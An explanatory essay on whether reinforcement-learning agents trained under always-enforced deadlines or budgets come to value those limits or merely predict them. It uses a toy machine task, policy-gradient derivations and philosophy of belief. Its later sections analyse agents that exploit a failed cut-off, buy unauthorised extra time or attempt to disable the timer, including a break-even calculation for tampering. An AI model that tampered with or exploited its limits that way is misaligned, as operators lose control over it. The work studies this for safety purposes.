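# Why always-enforced limits give training no signal to separate valuing a limit from modelling it

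## How a deadline or budget enters an agent's training

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, seeing the result of each before choosing the next. Developers usually set a limit on the agent, such as a deadline or a budget of steps, tool calls, money or tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). In training, the software often enforces this limit without exception, stopping every attempt when the time or budget runs out. Agents can learn to perform very well under such a limit, but their performance doesn't show whether they have come to care about it or have only learned to expect it.

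Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward mainly for moving forward. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained agents to control it under a fixed time limit and gave them the remaining time as an input. The agents learned to hop efficiently and then, just before time ran out, to throw the robot forward into a fall, which the researchers called a "photo finish". The dive adds some distance, and the fall loses no reward because the simulation stops before it matters. In a longer simulation, the fall would have ended the run.

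Two descriptions fit the agent that dives. It may value only the distance covered before the deadline, or it may value distance at any time and predict that the robot will go no further once the deadline arrives. Both agents would dive at the same moment and earn the same reward. But if they learned that the deadline was gone, the agent that values distance at any time would keep hopping, while the other would have no reason to.

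### Reinforcement learning on a five-step task

A much smaller task with the same structure can be solved by hand. A machine starts out making 1 unit per step. At each step, the agent either makes units at the machine's current rate or upgrades the machine, which permanently raises the rate by 1 but produces nothing during that step. After 5 steps, the training software stops the agent.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. OpenAI's *Part 1*, from an online course for beginners, defines its basic terms, which apply easily to the machine. The *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, here the machine's rate and the number of steps gone. An *action* is what the agent does in that state. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action, usually by giving each available action a probability. The *reward* is the number the agent receives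 after an action, here the units made in that step, and the *return* is the sum of rewards. An *episode* is one whole attempt, from its start to its end or cut-off. When the agent is a language model, the policy is the model itself, an action is the text it writes in one turn, and there is often only one reward, given at the end, which is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one.

What is the best policy for the machine? Upgrades should come first, since making units before an upgrade means making them at a lower rate than necessary. So only the number of upgrades, *k*, is left to settle. With *k* upgrades the agent has 5 − *k* steps left for production at a rate of 1 + *k*, and the output is

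(5 − *k*)(1 + *k*),

which gives 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0 units for *k* = 0 to 5. Two upgrades followed by three steps of production are best, with 9 units. A third upgrade would sacrifice the 3 units the machine could make in that step and add 1 unit to each of the 2 steps remaining, a net loss of 1.

The best plan depends on the cut-off. With 7 steps, three upgrades would be best, yielding 16 units. So a good policy for the 5-step task has to reflect the number 5 somehow, whether in what the agent wants, what it predicts, or just a fixed sequence of moves learned in training.

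Training usually finds good policies by *policy gradient*. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains that this method makes an action more probable if it tends to bring a high return and less probable if it tends to bring a low one. The agent makes some attempts, choosing its actions partly at random. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters (in a neural network, its weights) so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely in the same states. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the simplest version, REINFORCE, which scales the adjustment for every action in an attempt by the return of the whole attempt.

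Suppose the agent tries the machine four times. In the first attempt it upgrades twice and then produces (9 units), in the second it only produces (5), in the third it produces four times and then pointlessly upgrades (4), and in the fourth it alternates, starting with production (6). The average is 6. A common refinement subtracts that average from each score, leaving +3, −1, −2 and 0. The update then makes the actions of the 9-unit attempt more likely and those of the 5-unit and 4-unit attempts less likely, while the 6-unit attempt contributes nothing. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, train language-model agents in essentially this way, with eight attempts per group, all at the same task and under the same budget. The update is computed from the scores and the recorded actions, with no separate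 term for the agent's reasons for an action.

### Four ways to impose a limit

Developers can bring a limit into training by ending the episode at the limit, penalising the agent for crossing it, stating it in the prompt, or showing the agent at each turn how much remains. They often combine these methods, and the combination strongly affects what the agent can learn.

The training software can enforce a limit by ending the episode when the agent reaches it. This alone can change behaviour a lot, because an unfinished attempt usually earns nothing. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems and gave zero reward to any answer that ran past a fixed length. Early in training, nearly half the problems produced no reward in sixteen attempts, mostly because every answer was too long. With some fixes to the training algorithm, the models first shortened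 their answers sharply, then lengthened them again until they used most of the allowed length. Average length fell by over 70% with no loss of accuracy.

Pardo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cut-off. The deadline may be part of the task, as with the machine. Or it may be a convenience for a researcher who wants the agent to be able to go on indefinitely, but who resets the simulation often so that it meets varied situations. For the second kind, they recommend an update that adds, at the cut-off, an estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to earn. Hopper agents trained this way, in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps. So a cut-off doesn't by itself teach an agent to ignore the future. The puzzle about limits concerns deadlines that are part of the task, where nothing beyond the cut-off counts towards the update.

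**Penalising** overruns lets the agent continue past the limit but lowers its score. Lamb and colleagues test several such rules. The simplest, Gate, gives zero reward to any attempt that goes over budget, even if it solves the task. A harsher variant, Gate-Neg, gives −1. When the agent goes over, the episode includes actions taken past the limit, so the training update can change how likely those actions are.

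The developer states the limit in the prompt. Lamb and colleagues' agents work in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that they operate by writing Python code. Each task comes with a total budget and an instruction to stay strictly within it.

**Showing what remains.** After each turn the agent receives an updated count of what it has left. Pardo and colleagues show why this helps with a toy problem in which a jump earns 1 point but lands the agent in a trap, where it loses a point for every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, which is impossible for an agent that can't tell how much time is left. If the limit never varies, as with the machine, the agent can count its own steps and doesn't need a countdown.

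Telling an agent its limit does little by itself to make the agent stay within it. Lamb and colleagues gave every agent its total and remaining budget, including untrained models and a comparison group, GRPO-Std, whose reward ignored the budget. The larger untrained model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its episodes. GRPO-Std training improved compliance, but it remained weak, and the agents used roughly the same amount regardless of the budget in the prompt.

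| Training set-up | Cut-off at the limit | Penalty for crossing | Total stated | Remainder shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper with time input, Pardo and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes |
| Trunc, Lamb and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gate, Lamb and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes |
| GRPO-Std, Lamb and colleagues | no | no | yes | yes |

A limit is *always-enforced* if it cuts the agent off in every training episode, whatever the agent does. Trunc, the clearest example, halts the episode before any action that would overdraw the budget and scores whatever the agent has achieved by then. Lamb and colleagues note that every Trunc episode therefore complies with the budget, so compliance during training is no evidence that the agent has learned to stop without a cut-off. To test whether it has, they remove the cut-off and measure *natural compliance*, how often the agent finishes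 within the stated budget by its own choice.

One training run can contain both crossable and always-enforced limits. Under Gate, the larger model could exceed its stated step budget, which was never more than 29 turns, but no AppWorld episode could continue past turn 40.

Agents in actual use face less rigid limits. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a page of developer documentation, describes a token countdown that the model sees as it works and calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap"; a separate setting always cuts off the output at its limit. Operators can also move a hard cap in the middle of a task. Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates this with an agent that researches a software market under a cap of ten cents. The platform checks spending only between requests, so it paused the agent at twelve cents, before the agent had written anything. Avilla then raised the cap to five dollars,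 and the agent resumed and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. An agent trained only under fixed limits may well encounter adjustable ones in use.

### World models, inductive bias and goal misgeneralisation

A *world model* is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. In the machine task, it would include the fact that an upgrade raises the rate by 1, and perhaps the fact that production ends after step 5. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) separates this predictive part from the part that scores outcomes when an agent plans, and points out that better predictions let an agent pursue a bad goal more competently without correcting the goal. An agent need not have a world model. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) notes that agents trained in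 environments with little variety tend to memorise simple action sequences. The machine task has no variety.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning process prefer one solution among those that fit the training equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Training had not rewarded colour over shape, yet the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, so the preference came from something in the network or the learning algorithm.

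*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal that coincided with the intended one in training. In the standard example, also from Langosco and colleagues, a video game rewards the agent for reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the phenomenon by behaviour alone and does not require that the agent represent a goal internally. Valuing a limit and modelling it differ in what happens inside the agent, so a behavioural definition alone isn't enough to determine which one an agent is doing.

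Episode length alone can produce the effect. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps and tested it in episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is sensible. Later, the agent has often destroyed all the monsters and shields are useless, but this agent kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps had experienced the monster-free stage and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

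*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that the wrong goal can survive training when situations that would separate it from the right one are rare. Even a few can help. In the coin game, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. For an always-enforced limit, the most direct test would be an episode in which the agent is still running after its deadline, but training contains no such episodes.

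## What separates valuing a limit from modelling it

An agent *values* a limit if the limit is part of its goal, so that it respects the limit even when nothing enforces it. An agent *models* a limit if it predicts that the limit will stop it and plans accordingly. An agent can do both, just as a museum visitor can think it rude to stay past closing time and also expect the guards to clear the rooms. If a deadline is always enforced, an agent that only values it and an agent that only models it can make the same plans, even though they might act differently if they were still running after the deadline.

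### Five agents at the same machine

Five agents could all solve the five-step machine task by upgrading twice and then producing for three steps, and still have different goals. In the definitions below, "units" covers everything the agent makes, however long the run lasts. The agent may stop early, but it never gains by doing so in the five-step task.

- The stop-valuing agent disvalues acting after a fixed point. Its utility is units made minus 10 for each step taken after step 5.
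- The time-bounded agent cares only about results obtained before a fixed point and is indifferent to what follows. Its utility is units made in steps 1 to 5.
- The compliance-valuing agent values staying within whatever limit its operator currently sets. Its utility is units made minus 10 for each step taken after step *L*, where *L* is the limit now in force. In training, *L* is always 5.
- The limit-predicting agent has a goal with no limit in it. Its utility is simply units made. The number 5 appears only in its world model, as a prediction that production ends after step 5.
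- The habit-driven agent repeats the rewarded sequence (upgrade, upgrade, produce, produce, produce) without representing the limit as goal or prediction. It has no utility function.

One could invent a utility function for the habit-driven agent, such as 1 for performing that sequence and 0 for anything else, but it would not help an observer who already knows the sequence predict anything more. Dennett (1981) makes the same point about a lectern in *True Believers*. Someone could describe the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description would correctly predict that the lectern stays put, but only because the person giving it already knew that.

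The time-bounded agent is easy to confuse with the stop-valuing one, but the difference matters if an agent needs to stop on time. After step 5, the stop-valuing agent has a reason to stop, because every further step lowers its utility by 10. The time-bounded agent has no reason to prefer stopping to continuing. Its utility would be the same whether it idled, kept producing or wrecked the machine, so any slight influence, such as a leftover habit of producing or a user's request, could determine what it does.

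Valuing a fixed limit also differs from valuing whatever limit the operator has set. Suppose the operator shortens the limit to 3 steps but forgets to change the timer, which still cuts the agent off after step 5. The compliance-valuing agent upgrades once, produces twice and stops with 4 units, the most it can make in 3 steps. The stop-valuing agent continues to step 5 and makes 9 units, because its goal is to stop at step 5 and doesn't include following the operator's new instruction.

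The penalty of 10 is arbitrary, and its size affects behaviour too. If the timer broke for long enough to allow 34 steps, the best plan would make 306 units. The stop-valuing agent would have 16 left after a penalty of 290 for the 29 extra steps, which is more than the 9 it gets by stopping. The compliance-valuing agent would make the same calculation. So an agent can have a limit in its goal and still cross it when the gain from crossing exceeds the penalty.

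### Three tests

Three changes to the task show the differences. Each offers enough extra time to extend the run from 5 steps to 9. With 9 steps and *k* upgrades, the output is (9 − *k*)(1 + *k*), which reaches its maximum of 25 units at four upgrades.

In the *authorised extension*, the operator announces at the start that the limit is now 9, and the timer changes to match. In the *failed cut-off*, the stated limit is still 5, but the agent learns at the start that the timer is faulty and won't stop it until step 9. In the *extension for sale*, the agent can exchange some of the units it makes for a run of 9 steps.

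| Agent | Authorised extension | Failed cut-off | Extension for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-valuing | stops after step 5 with 9 units | stops after step 5 with 9 units | pays nothing |
| Time-bounded | 9 units by step 5, then indifferent | 9 units by step 5, then indifferent | pays nothing from units made by step 5 |
| Compliance-valuing | upgrades four times, 25 units | stops after step 5 with 9 units | pays up to 16 units if the operator permits buying |
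| Limit-predicting | upgrades four times, 25 units | upgrades four times, 25 units | pays up to 16 units |
| Habit-driven | undefined after step 5 | undefined after step 5 | undefined |

The failed cut-off separates the compliance-valuing agent from the limit-predicting one. The limit is still in force, so the compliance-valuing agent stops, but the limit-predicting agent no longer has a reason to. An authorised extension can't separate them, because both make full use of it. When Avilla's agent resumed work after its spending cap went up, it did what either of them would have done.

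In both cases, the time-bounded agent makes its 9 units by step 5 and leaves the machine running at a rate of 3. The four remaining steps could add as many as 12 units, so its final total could be anywhere from 9 to 21, and its goal ranks all of these outcomes equally. It can't reach 25, because it never makes the early upgrades whose benefits would come only later.

This is why the agent has to learn of the extra time at the start. If a limit-predicting agent found out only at step 6, it would already have stopped at two upgrades and could produce at most 21 units, the same total as a time-bounded agent that happened to keep producing. If both know from the start, an observer could tell them apart at step 3, before either reaches the limit, because the limit-predicting agent upgrades a third time while the time-bounded agent starts producing.

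The maximum price of 16 units is the difference between 25 and 9. The limit-predicting agent would pay a stranger who offered to disable the timer as much as an operator openly selling extensions, since both give it four more steps. The compliance-valuing agent pays only if the purchase changes the limit in force. The time-bounded agent refuses to give up any unit made by step 5, but it would be indifferent to paying later from later production.

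The habit-driven agent's sequence has five moves, and its definition doesn't specify a sixth. A real network always produces some output, so a habit-driven one would do something at step 6, perhaps produce again or start the sequence over. We can't predict which from its success under the old limit. Even its first five moves are uncertain once a new announcement or an offer of sale appears in its input.

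### Direction of fit

Philosophers describe the difference between wanting something to be true and believing that it is as a difference in *direction of fit*. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what the man buys. The two lists could be identical, but if the purchases don't match the shopping list, the mistake is in what the man bought, whereas if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in that list.

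The number 5 can have either role in the machine task. For the stop-valuing agent, it works like the shopping list, so if the agent is still acting at step 6, its conduct is wrong. For the limit-predicting agent, it works like the detective's record, so if production is still going at step 6, the prediction was wrong and the agent should correct it.

Michael Smith turned this picture into a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire that it be so tends to last and disposes the person to bring it about. The failed cut-off is an almost direct test of this difference. On learning that the timer is faulty, the limit-predicting agent drops its 5 and the stop-valuing agent keeps its 5. The compliance-valuing agent has both a belief about which limit is in force and a desire to stay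 within it. An announcement from the operator changes the belief, but a faulty timer changes neither.

Sobel and Copp argue that Smith's criterion gets some cases wrong. For example, Fred stays sure that it won't rain even as enormous black clouds approach. Experienced drivers often see what look like puddles on a hot road and have no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. An agent could be stubborn in a similar way. If the timer stopped it after step 5 in every one of a million training episodes, it might dismiss a message about a fault, or take the message for a trick, and upgrade only twice, as usual. A tester who ended the run at step 5 could then conclude that the agent valued the limit, when it had only kept its prediction. Letting the run continue is a better check. At step 6 the agent is evidently still running, and a stubborn predictor would go on producing. Continued production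 would at least rule out a strong wish to stop.

Their example of someone whose desire fails the criterion is Sue, a fair-weather fan who stops wanting the 49ers to win whenever they start losing. An agent might likewise care about stopping only while something makes it stop. If the timer failed, its concern would vanish and it would behave like the limit-predicting agent. Valuing a limit, as defined here, means respecting it when nothing enforces it, so this agent doesn't value the limit.

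Sobel and Copp's main objection to Smith's criterion is a dilemma about the perception it relies on. If someone can have the perception without believing it, they may dismiss it as an illusion, as the driver does, and the criterion gives the wrong result. If having the perception already involves believing it, the criterion is circular. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to explain belief without presupposing it. Someone testing an agent has a more modest aim and can take the notion of belief for granted. But they still face a similar circularity in practice, because to infer the agent's goal from what it does when the timer fails, they have to assume something about what the agent believes about the timer.

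Donald Davidson's account of action includes this dependence. Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that what Davidson calls the primary reason for an action always consists of a pro-attitude (a desire or something like one) and a suitably related belief, and that this reason causes the action. At step 3 of the original task, the agent produces instead of upgrading again. Two different pairs of desire and belief could explain this. The agent may want units by step 5 and believe that a third upgrade would leave it with fewer by then, or it may want as many units as it can ever get and believe that production ends after step 5.

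Davidson also pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that reason being why they did it. Similarly, if an agent both dislikes overruns and expects the timer to stop it, the dislike might never have influenced its moves. A failed cut-off removes the expectation, so what the agent does next depends on whether the dislike is strong enough to stop it without help.

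### Whether agents that behave alike can differ

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which belief and desire an agent has. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) examines whether language models have beliefs and desires at all, and the most radical view it discusses challenges that assumption. According to *interpretivism* (Goldstein and Levinstein call it interpretationism), a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in sufficiently complex ways that beliefs and desires best explain. It isn't directly relevant whether the system has internal states of a certain kind. In Dennett's version, to believe something is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

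An interpretivist could therefore object to the distinction. Throughout training, "it wants units by step 5" and "it wants units and expects to be stopped after step 5" predict every move equally well. If having a goal is only a matter of which interpretation is best, and two interpretations tie, there seems to be no answer to which goal the agent really has. Dennett, in *Real Patterns*, quotes a comparison from Davidson that makes this sound harmless. Air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, because both numbers describe the same temperature.

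But the two interpretations of the agent predict different behaviour at step 6, whereas switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes a prediction. An agent that has never run past its deadline can still be disposed to carry on, or to stop, if it gets the chance, just as a glass that nobody has dropped can still be fragile. These dispositions are real differences between agents even when no episode has revealed them.

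Interpretivists can accept this reply, because most of them define beliefs and desires in terms of dispositions. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who defines a desire as a disposition to do what would tend to satisfy it if one's beliefs were true. This definition covers what the agent would do if it believed the timer was broken. The objection applies fully only to someone who considers nothing but the agent's past behaviour.

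Dennett points out that the states of a simple thermostat could be about heat and a boiler, but the same mechanism, connected to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, an ear, some facts about geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, fewer interpretations fit, until in practice (though never in principle) only one remains. An agent that has only ever met an always-enforced limit of 5 is close to the simple thermostat, because many interpretations fit it. If it can also read announcements, check whether the timer works and negotiate for more time, its behaviour can show in many more ways whether it values the limit or only models it.

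On this reply, an observer who has seen only training behaviour may still be unable to tell what the agent would do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The AI knows exactly how well each treatment works on the patients it has seen, but then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit the old data equally well but recommend opposite treatments for the new patients. On one model, B succeeds 80% of the time and A 20%. On the other, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 40%. Watching the AI treat the old patients won't show which model it has learned. In this example the AI's goal is known and only its model of the world is in doubt, whereas with a limit both are in doubt.

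Dennett has a stronger form of the objection, which appealing to untried situations doesn't fully answer. In *Real Patterns*, two observers, Brown and Jones, interpret a woman called Ella. Their interpretations mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones doesn't. Dennett argues that even if she does, Jones needn't be wrong about her overall. Jones can treat the event as noise, as Brown did after failing to predict whether she would order steak or lobster. If both interpretations do equally well over the long run, there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them correct.

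Some agents may neither clearly value a limit nor clearly lack that value. Suppose an agent stops at its stated limit in 60% of the runs where the timer has failed, with no discernible pattern to when it stops. One observer could say that it values compliance but has lapses, and another that it doesn't care about the limit but often fails to notice that it is free to continue. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel calls the corresponding situations for belief "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right either to say that someone has a particular belief or to deny it.

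Dennett's argument applies much less to an agent that behaves consistently. He accepts that evidence can refute an interpretation when defending it takes increasingly far-fetched explanations, such as that someone didn't believe a gun was loaded because they mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. If an agent upgrades four times whenever it learns that the timer is broken, and twice whenever the timer works, anyone who says that it wants to stop at step 5 will soon need explanations like that.

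### Networks without a separable goal

A realist about beliefs and desires might want to skip the behavioural tests and look inside the network to find what role the 5 plays. Some experiments of this kind have worked. Goldstein and Levinstein describe one on a model that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found what appeared to be its internal record of the board, altered that record, and saw the predicted moves change, which shows that the model was using it. But a record of the board resembles a belief, because it represents how things are. The experiment found nothing that resembles a desire, which would guide action towards a goal, and a network that selects actions may have no distinct part that works like one.

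In the utility functions above, an agent has a goal, a separate world model, and a planner that uses both. Policy-gradient training doesn't impose that division, and it may produce a large collection of tendencies in which wanting and predicting are never separate. Dennett notes that a system can follow a sensible rule without representing it explicitly, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics. An agent could respect a limit in the same way, in which case the network need not contain a 5 stored as either a goal or a prediction.

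In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an open-weight language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small grid mazes towards a goal square. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map that included the agent's position and the goal's location. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map, and reflecting or rotating a maze made no significant difference to performance. So describing the agent as trying to reach the goal square fits its behaviour well and corresponds to something inside the network. But the goal's location is a fact about the maze, so finding it on the agent's map doesn't show that the network has a separate component for wanting to get there.

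The same experiments included a maze with a key but no door for it to open. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key about two thirds of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often there than in a matching maze without the key (71.4% against 75.5%). The agent may have wanted the key, or it may have half expected a door. Both explanations are possible because its instructions explained what keys and doors do, and its map was only coarse. So even when an agent can see the whole maze, it can be unclear whether it values something or has a mistaken picture of its situation. A third possibility is that the key triggers a learned tendency to approach keys, which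 is neither a goal nor a prediction.

Suppose goals are only summaries of dispositions. Saying that an agent values a limit would then mean only that it stops there whether or not anything enforces the limit, doesn't pay for unauthorised time, and so on. The three tests would still apply, since they measure what the agent does and don't depend on any component inside it. The distinction would also still matter in practice, because an operator whose timer has failed needs to know whether the agent will stop.

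It is harder to infer the result of one test from another when an agent has a loose collection of tendencies rather than a single goal. The limit-predicting agent has a single goal, so if it exploits a broken timer, it will also pay up to 16 units to have a working one disabled. An agent with a loose collection of tendencies could reliably stop at its stated limit when the timer fails and still buy extra time without permission, because training never connected the two situations. A developer who suspects that an agent is like this would have to test it separately in each kind of situation, and could draw only weak conclusions about untested situations.

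## The argument that enforced limits leave no signal, premise by premise

The argument that reward can't separate valuing a limit from modelling it has four premises:

1. The cut-off comes in every training episode, whatever the agent does.
2. Reward counts only what happens before the cut-off.
3. The rival agents plan equally well, so they act alike until the cut-off.
4. Nothing but reward trains the agent.

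If all four premises are true, the agents' training records contain the same actions and rewards. Training might still produce one agent far more often than another, but something other than reward would have to be the cause. Each premise can fail in practice. Some failures favour an agent that would stop of its own accord, and others favour one that would carry on.

### Five agents with the same score

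In the five-step machine task, no run continues past step 5. The stop-valuing agent's penalty is therefore always 10 × 0, and so is the compliance-valuing agent's, because the limit in force is always 5. The time-bounded agent ignores units made after step 5, but no run produces any. On every run that can occur in training, these three utility functions give the same value as the limit-predicting agent's, which is the number of units made. This includes runs with mistakes, such as one with three upgrades, which is worth 8 to each agent.

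So all four agents upgrade twice and then produce three times, collecting rewards of 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3, for a return of 9. The habit-driven agent performs the same sequence without calculating anything. It can do this because the machine has a fixed starting state and no randomness, and Pardo and colleagues point out that an optimal policy can depend on time alone in such tasks.

### What the policy gradient contains

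Let θ be the policy's parameters and π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) the probability of action *a*ₜ given *h*ₜ, everything the agent has observed so far. The probability of a complete run is the product of the agent's five action probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses, including the timer's. Training adjusts θ to raise *J*(θ), the average return over the runs that the policy generates.

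To find how *J* changes with θ, take the logarithm of the run's probability, which turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain θ, so they vanish from the derivative. What remains is

∇*J*(θ) = E[ *R* × (∇log π(*a*₁ | *h*₁) + ∇log π(*a*₂ | *h*₂) + … + ∇log π(*a*₅ | *h*₅)) ],

where E is the average over runs and *R* is the return. Each ∇log π term is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that action more likely. No run contains a sixth action, so the sum has no sixth term. Lamb and colleagues derive the same expression for their language-model agents, with a sum that ends where the episode ends. Under Trunc, this is the last action the agent can afford.

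Training can still change behaviour at step 6, because that behaviour may depend on the same parameters as behaviour at steps 1 to 5. If the policy is a lookup table with a separate entry for each step, training never alters the entry for step 6, so an agent that reached that step would act on the entry's initial values, perhaps choosing at random. But suppose the policy responds only to the machine's rate, upgrading at rates 1 and 2 and producing at rate 3. This policy also earns 9, and because the machine would still be at rate 3 in step 6, the agent would keep producing.

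Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, for a controller that steers a simple mathematical system towards zero. The controller multiplies the system's state, a list of numbers, by a matrix that training adjusts. With only a few starting states in training, infinitely many matrices achieve the best possible score, and they can differ arbitrarily on other starting states. Policy gradient started from a matrix of zeros, and after training the controller still did nothing in any direction perpendicular to every state visited in training. But when the system's own motion took it in new directions during training, the controller learned to handle some starting states it had never trained on.

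Neural networks showed a similar pattern. A controller for a simulated quadcopter learned to recover almost perfectly from starting heights below any in its training set. The quadcopter had fallen through those heights early in training, before the controller had any skill.

Step 6 of the machine task is only partly new in this sense. The agent has often seen the machine at rate 3, but it has never seen the clock read 6. What it does there depends on how its network combines the rate and the clock reading.

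### Equal reward without equal updates

"No signal" here means that two agents have the same expected reward if they give the same probabilities to the same actions in every situation that can arise before the cut-off. Training may still change their parameters differently, and it may be more likely to produce one agent than the other. The ∇log π terms depend on how a network computes its actions, and two networks that act alike may compute them very differently.

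Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a case simple enough to solve. Their policy is a mixture of fixed component policies, and training can change only how often it follows each one. Every component has an adjustable score, and a higher score means a larger share of the mixture. Policy gradient changes the score of component *i* at the rate

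*w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*),

where *w*ᵢ is the component's current share, *r*ᵢ is its expected reward and *r̄* is the average reward of the whole mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, unless all components earn the same, the shares of the worse ones shrink to zero. Among components that tie for best, any initial lead grows.

A mixture might follow the limit-predicting agent 40% of the time, the time-bounded agent 20% of the time and, for the remaining 40%, an agent that only ever produces. The first two agents each earn 9 units and the third earns 5, so the average reward is 7.4. Their scores change at rates of 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64, 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 and 0.4 × (−2.4) = −0.96, respectively. The limit-predicting agent's score rises twice as fast as the time-bounded agent's only because the mixture follows it twice as often, and this widens its initial two-to-one lead.

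If the mixture contained only agents that earn 9, every rate would be zero and no share would change. The lead grows only while training is still eliminating agents that earn less. Its growth also depends on the update rule. If each share grew or shrank by a percentage equal to *r*ᵢ − *r̄*, the two tied agents would grow by the same percentage and their ratio would stay at two to one. Inductive bias enters because agents with equal reward can receive unequal updates, though it may do more than break ties.

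One experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues contains a tie of this kind. They first trained a small language model to imitate three policies for answering multiple-choice questions labelled with a year. Each policy answered questions up to its own cut-off year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the training transcripts, respectively. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies both answer. Afterwards the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, leaving at most 19% for the 2026 policy. The ratio of the 2025 policy to the 2026 policy rose from three to one in the transcripts to at least four to one.

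On questions labelled 2026, one policy answers and the other refuses. Reward on the 2025 questions didn't favour either policy, but the earlier imitation training had already favoured the 2025 policy. The result fits the theorem, although an experiment on a small model with artificial labels is weak evidence about how large such an advantage usually becomes.

### If the timer sometimes fails

Suppose the timer is broken in a small share of training episodes, so they run to step 9, and the agent can see at the start that it is broken. If the developer's score for these episodes includes every unit, the limit-predicting agent's 25 units exceed every rival's total, as in the failed cut-off test, so training favours the agent that overruns.

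If the score includes only the first five steps, the limit-predicting agent does worst, with 5 units, because it uses four steps for upgrades and only one for production. The stop-valuing, time-bounded and compliance-valuing agents still tie at 9 units. The habit-driven agent also earns 9, as long as signs of a broken timer don't disrupt its sequence.

Now suppose the agent discovers the fault only at step 6, and the score still covers the first five steps. All five agents earn 9. The update contains terms for the later steps, but they cancel out on average because nothing the agent does there affects its score. Training can favour stopping or continuing only if the choice affects reward.

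Even a perfectly reliable timer can cost an agent reward if the agent hopes to get round it. The limit-predicting agent might spend its first step trying to disable the timer. Failure leaves four steps, enough for 6 units at most. Success would leave eight steps of a nine-step run, enough for 20. If *p* is the agent's estimate of the chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile when

20*p* + 6(1 − *p*) > 9,

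or when *p* is above 3/14, about 21%. In training the attempt always fails and loses 3 units, so the update makes it rarer.

This separates an agent that keeps tampering from the others. But an agent can give up tampering by learning that it doesn't work, while still wanting as many units as it can get. A well-informed limit-predicting agent therefore stays tied with the other four. If it asks the operator for an extension instead of tampering, the compliance-valuing agent may have the same reason to ask, and would lose the same 3 units if the answer is always no.

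### Effects that outlast the episode

An agent's actions can still have effects after a limit stops it from acting. For example, a successor might take over the machine after step 5 and produce units for 4 more steps, while reward still counts only the units made by step 5.

| Upgrades by the agent | Reward (units by step 5) | Successor's units | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
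| 2 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

An agent that wants units made, no matter when or by whom, upgrades four times. This yields 25 units in total but a reward of only 5, so training pushes the agent away from this plan. The original definitions of the five agents counted only the units each agent made itself, so under them a successor changes nothing.

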